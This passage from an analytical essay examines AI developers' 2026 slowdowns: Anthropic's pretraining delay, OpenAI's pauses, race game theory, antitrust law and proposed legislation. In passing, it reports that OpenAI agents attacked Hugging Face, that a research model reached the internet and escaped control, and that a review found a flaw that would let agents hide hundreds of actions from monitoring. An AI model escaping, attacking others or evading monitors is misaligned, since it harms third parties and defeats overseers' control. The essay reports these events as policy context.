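On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published the second part of his essay. He announced that Anthropic, which had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November, would now wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

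Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models, postponed full internal use of one, and adopted its 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve later ones. Customers can still buy everything it already sells, as Rojas notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

The main measures that slowed training or research were these:

| Announced | Developer | What it held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
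|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy | 2 weeks | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| September | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |
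| November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days per model | To keep self-improvement from running out of control |

OpenAI acted both times because something had gone wrong, whereas Amodei says neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted Anthropic's training delay. A company whose agents have just escaped has reason to stop for its own sake, since another escape could bring lawsuits or wreck its own systems.

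### What rivals did, and what slowing down cost

Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30, less than three weeks after Amodei's first essay, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. Google then rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That article is a repost hostile to Amodei, so it is a weak source for the count. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

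Google and Anthropic both kept releasing models after Amodei's September appeal. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and two more models in November. The last of Google's four releases came 12 days before Amodei announced the training delay, so these releases can't show how Google will respond to it.

OpenAI responded within hours by proposing industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, and asked other developers to make the same commitment (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with its ability to monitor the model. UA.News mentions no new training delay in OpenAI's response.

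OpenAI said that its September pause hurt its competitive position, and gave this as a reason for common standards. There is little public evidence of such harm. Siddiqui reports that in September, after the first pause, so many people were using Astra that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing power. In the short run, OpenAI had more demand than it could serve. Reports based on unnamed sources also said that its revenue rose sharply between August and late September.

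OpenAI did fall behind in model quality that autumn, if Mowshowitz was right that Opus 5.5 was the best model available. But Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's second pause began, so that pause can't explain why OpenAI was behind. The August pause might have contributed, as might OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The effect of losing a fortnight of training would be visible only when the delayed model came out, and outsiders would still have to guess how good the model would have been without the delay.

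It is too early to see any effect on Anthropic's sales. Its share price is no guide either, because index funds were buying on the day of the announcement and the stock had already risen from below its initial price of $83 the week before to $98.85 that morning.

Six weeks is also a small part of a year's progress. At the pace Epoch AI measures, the best score on its capabilities index rises by about 1.6 points in six weeks and 14 in a year. But Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's closest rival were three months behind and did not slow down, a delay that set Anthropic back the full six weeks would halve its lead.

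### Evaluators and pledges that depend on rivals

Embedded evaluators would shorten the time that a developer can race in secret. In the repeated version of the first payoff table, with each month as a round, a developer that secretly races gains one point a month until its rival finds out and races too, then loses one point a month. With 12 months of the race left, the cheater ends up 6 points behind if discovery takes three months, but 4 points ahead if it takes eight. A cheater therefore comes out ahead if discovery takes more than half of the time left.

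An evaluator with the same access as an employee might notice an unannounced training run within days. The discovery makes cheating unprofitable only if rivals learn of it and respond. Amodei wants evaluators to check training pipelines as well as finished models, and compares these evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

There is some evidence that outside reviewers find problems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found several new vulnerabilities in a 2026 pilot review at OpenAI. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.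 Evaluators need continuing access to verify fixes.

A conditional pledge is a promise to show restraint only if rivals do the same. Amodei comes close to this when he asks for limits on everyone, including Anthropic, but refuses to stop alone. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), defends this position with rough numbers. If Anthropic thinks there is an 80 percent chance that things go well when it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance when somebody else does, stopping alone looks like a bad bet.

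To turn this into a game, suppose also that Anthropic has one rival, that each is equally likely to win a race, and that a joint slowdown raises the chance of a good result to 90 percent. Anthropic sees these chances:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic slows down | 90% | 60% |
| Anthropic races | 80% | 70% |

Anthropic should slow down if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so, which makes this an assurance game. The rival may be just as sure that it is the safer of the two. If its numbers mirror Anthropic's, it should also slow down when it expects Anthropic to. The two can disagree about who is more careful, as long as both think slowing down together is better than either of them winning.

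A conditional pledge also needs a measure that both sides accept. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, and OpenAI calls it the closest thing to a "model IQ", according to UA.News. Pachocki admits that developers calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Two companies could therefore each believe that the other had crossed the threshold first.

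### Why companies can't simply agree

In step two of his September plan, Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The obstacle is probably competition law. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to delay better models, their customers would wait longer for those models than they would under competition, which is the kind of harm the law is meant to prevent.

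A safety motive may not protect developers from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so the society could not argue that competition itself was harmful. Courts have reason to be suspicious of such claims, since companies that agree to slow down can also delay safety improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled.

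Each company is still free to decide on its own to wait, as Anthropic did. A public offer to stop if a rival stops is legally riskier, since a regulator might see it as an invitation to collude. Companies have much more legal freedom to lobby together for a rule that binds them all, and Congress could exempt safety agreements from competition law.

### A legal speed limit and an international agreement

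In his November essay, Amodei proposes a federal law based on five principles. UA.News gives a detailed account of them:

- Developers would assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before selling it, and would report serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies or licensed organizations would test models, and a regulator could block one that was too dangerous.
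- Embedded evaluators would check that developers follow the rules.
- A significantly more powerful model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help improve later ones. An agency could extend this period, with narrow exceptions for safety work.
- The law would pace the frontier, either by limiting the computing power that companies spend on capabilities or by requiring specific safeguards at each level of capability. Amodei prefers safeguards, with an agency setting the levels.

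Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. During the wait, a developer continues to use its older models for research. Suppose a developer finishes a new frontier model every 48 days, about the time between Anthropic's September and November releases. With a 14-day wait, its researchers would use the previous model for less than a third of the time. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, they would always use a model one or two generations behind the latest.

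Such a law would apply to every frontier developer in the United States, so none would fall behind another by obeying it. If its penalty were larger than the gain from racing, the law would solve even a prisoner's dilemma. A voluntary wait doesn't bind competitors or penalize racing, which may be why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself while asking Congress for 60 to 90.

The law would not bind Chinese developers, so how long the United States could safely wait depends partly on how far they trail American developers. Amodei's third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, addresses this problem, but no court could punish a state that broke an agreement. Each government would therefore have to prefer keeping the agreement as long as the other did. Amodei welcomes the incident hotline with China and wants to keep restricting chip exports in the meantime. Those restrictions help preserve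 the American lead, but they might also make China less willing to trust an American offer of restraint.

### Is the delay real, and is it long enough?

Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asks whether the delay is "safety-washing", since outsiders never saw Anthropic's original schedule. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the following weeks on later stages of training, in which case it would have given up very little.

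Other commenters reply that a fake pause would risk people's trust in Anthropic for a minor gain, because many employees would know and one of them might expose it. Dearnaley adds that the company has made other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from capabilities to safety. These replies make outright deception unlikely, but they don't show how much progress Anthropic lost to the delay. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for some of the lost time. An embedded evaluator with access to old planning documents and computing records could settle much of the question.

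The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the measures are far too small even if they are real. He had already compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he should have written 85 instead of 50, and that the driver needs to stop. In his example, self-improvement takes off and six more generations of Claude follow. A 14-day wait for each would add at most 84 days. Even the legal version would add only 360 to 540 days, and probably much less, since older models would keep working during each wait.

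Amodei presents the 14-day waiting period as an experiment and a small first step, and says Anthropic may lengthen it. If his aim is to show that a waiting period is workable before Congress considers one, a short wait is enough. But it offers almost no protection if AI self-improvement takes off before Congress acts.

### Would the rules protect the companies that wrote them?

Critics also suspect that Amodei wants rules that would hurt his competitors. David Sacks, then AI czar, accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to serve itself. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) claims that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, argues that only companies with large legal teams could cope with such rules. He also complains that Amodei talks a lot about aligning AI but never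 about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

These critics gained some support in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. One of Anthropic's top lobbyists promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. In its June framework, Anthropic had said that Congress should override state safety laws only with a federal law at least as strong. In November, Amodei asked for federal rules that let states set stricter ones and don't shield companies from paying damages.

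Economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture. He argues that capture usually happens over years and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and many of them distrust the industry. Sacks has also said that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the US state offices known for long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that many industries do well despite safety regulation.

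Who would benefit depends on the rule. A test that costs every company the same amount burdens a startup much more than Anthropic, so a law with many such tests would favor incumbents unless it exempted small companies. A speed limit at the frontier restricts the leaders most, because a company a year behind can keep improving its models until it reaches the limit. Anthropic is asking for both kinds of rule, so its possible profit from one isn't a good argument against the other.

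### A ban instead of a speed limit

Some members of Congress want to go much further. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying that people must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

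If developers believed a ban on superintelligence would hold, they would lose much of their reason to cut corners now, because they could no longer expect to gain from building it first. A waiting period would only delay that gain. Under a ban, developers would still compete to sell ordinary AI.

Amodei replies that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, expects great benefits, and believes that developers can build AI safely. Part of this reply does not address the bill, because many of the medical benefits he describes might come from AI well short of superintelligence. His point about other countries is more relevant, since an American ban would not bind China. A ban would also need a definition of superintelligence that officials could apply before anyone had built it.

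In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say they would accept never building superintelligence if the alternative were losing control of it. But they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they value competition because it gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. According to UA.News, they don't explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

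### A strict trap, an assurance game, or neither?

Several events look like a strict trap. Google kept releasing models after the September appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for common rules because caution puts a company that acts alone at a disadvantage, and Anthropic's voluntary wait is at most a quarter as long as the one it wants everyone to accept. However, a company that prefers to race would also keep releasing models. Senior Google staff signed the July statement, but they were asking only for the ability to slow down, so their signatures don't show whether Google would use it.

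The commitments to embedded evaluators look more like an assurance game. Anthropic committed first and without conditions. Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. But a company gives up much less by accepting evaluators than by losing training time. The companies may therefore be in an assurance game over measures that require little sacrifice and in a trap over those that require a lot.

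OpenAI's two pauses fit neither game well. It stopped because its own models had escaped its control, and it might have done so even without rivals. If a company suffers quickly enough from its own carelessness, being careful is the better choice whatever other companies do. The pauses were also short, and OpenAI resumed once it had improved its defences.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain with either payoff table. It would have kept going in a strict trap, and in an assurance game it should have held back only after some sign that its rivals would too, but it saw a series of Gemini releases instead. The two-team race model explains the delay better, because the leader in that model uses part of its lead for safety even while the other team races. Anthropic's reputation with recruits and legislators may also have mattered. If its lead made the delay possible, the company should become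 less willing to wait as its rivals catch up. An early test will come in January, when Anthropic must decide whether its safeguards are good enough to start training, knowing what Google and OpenAI have done in the meantime.
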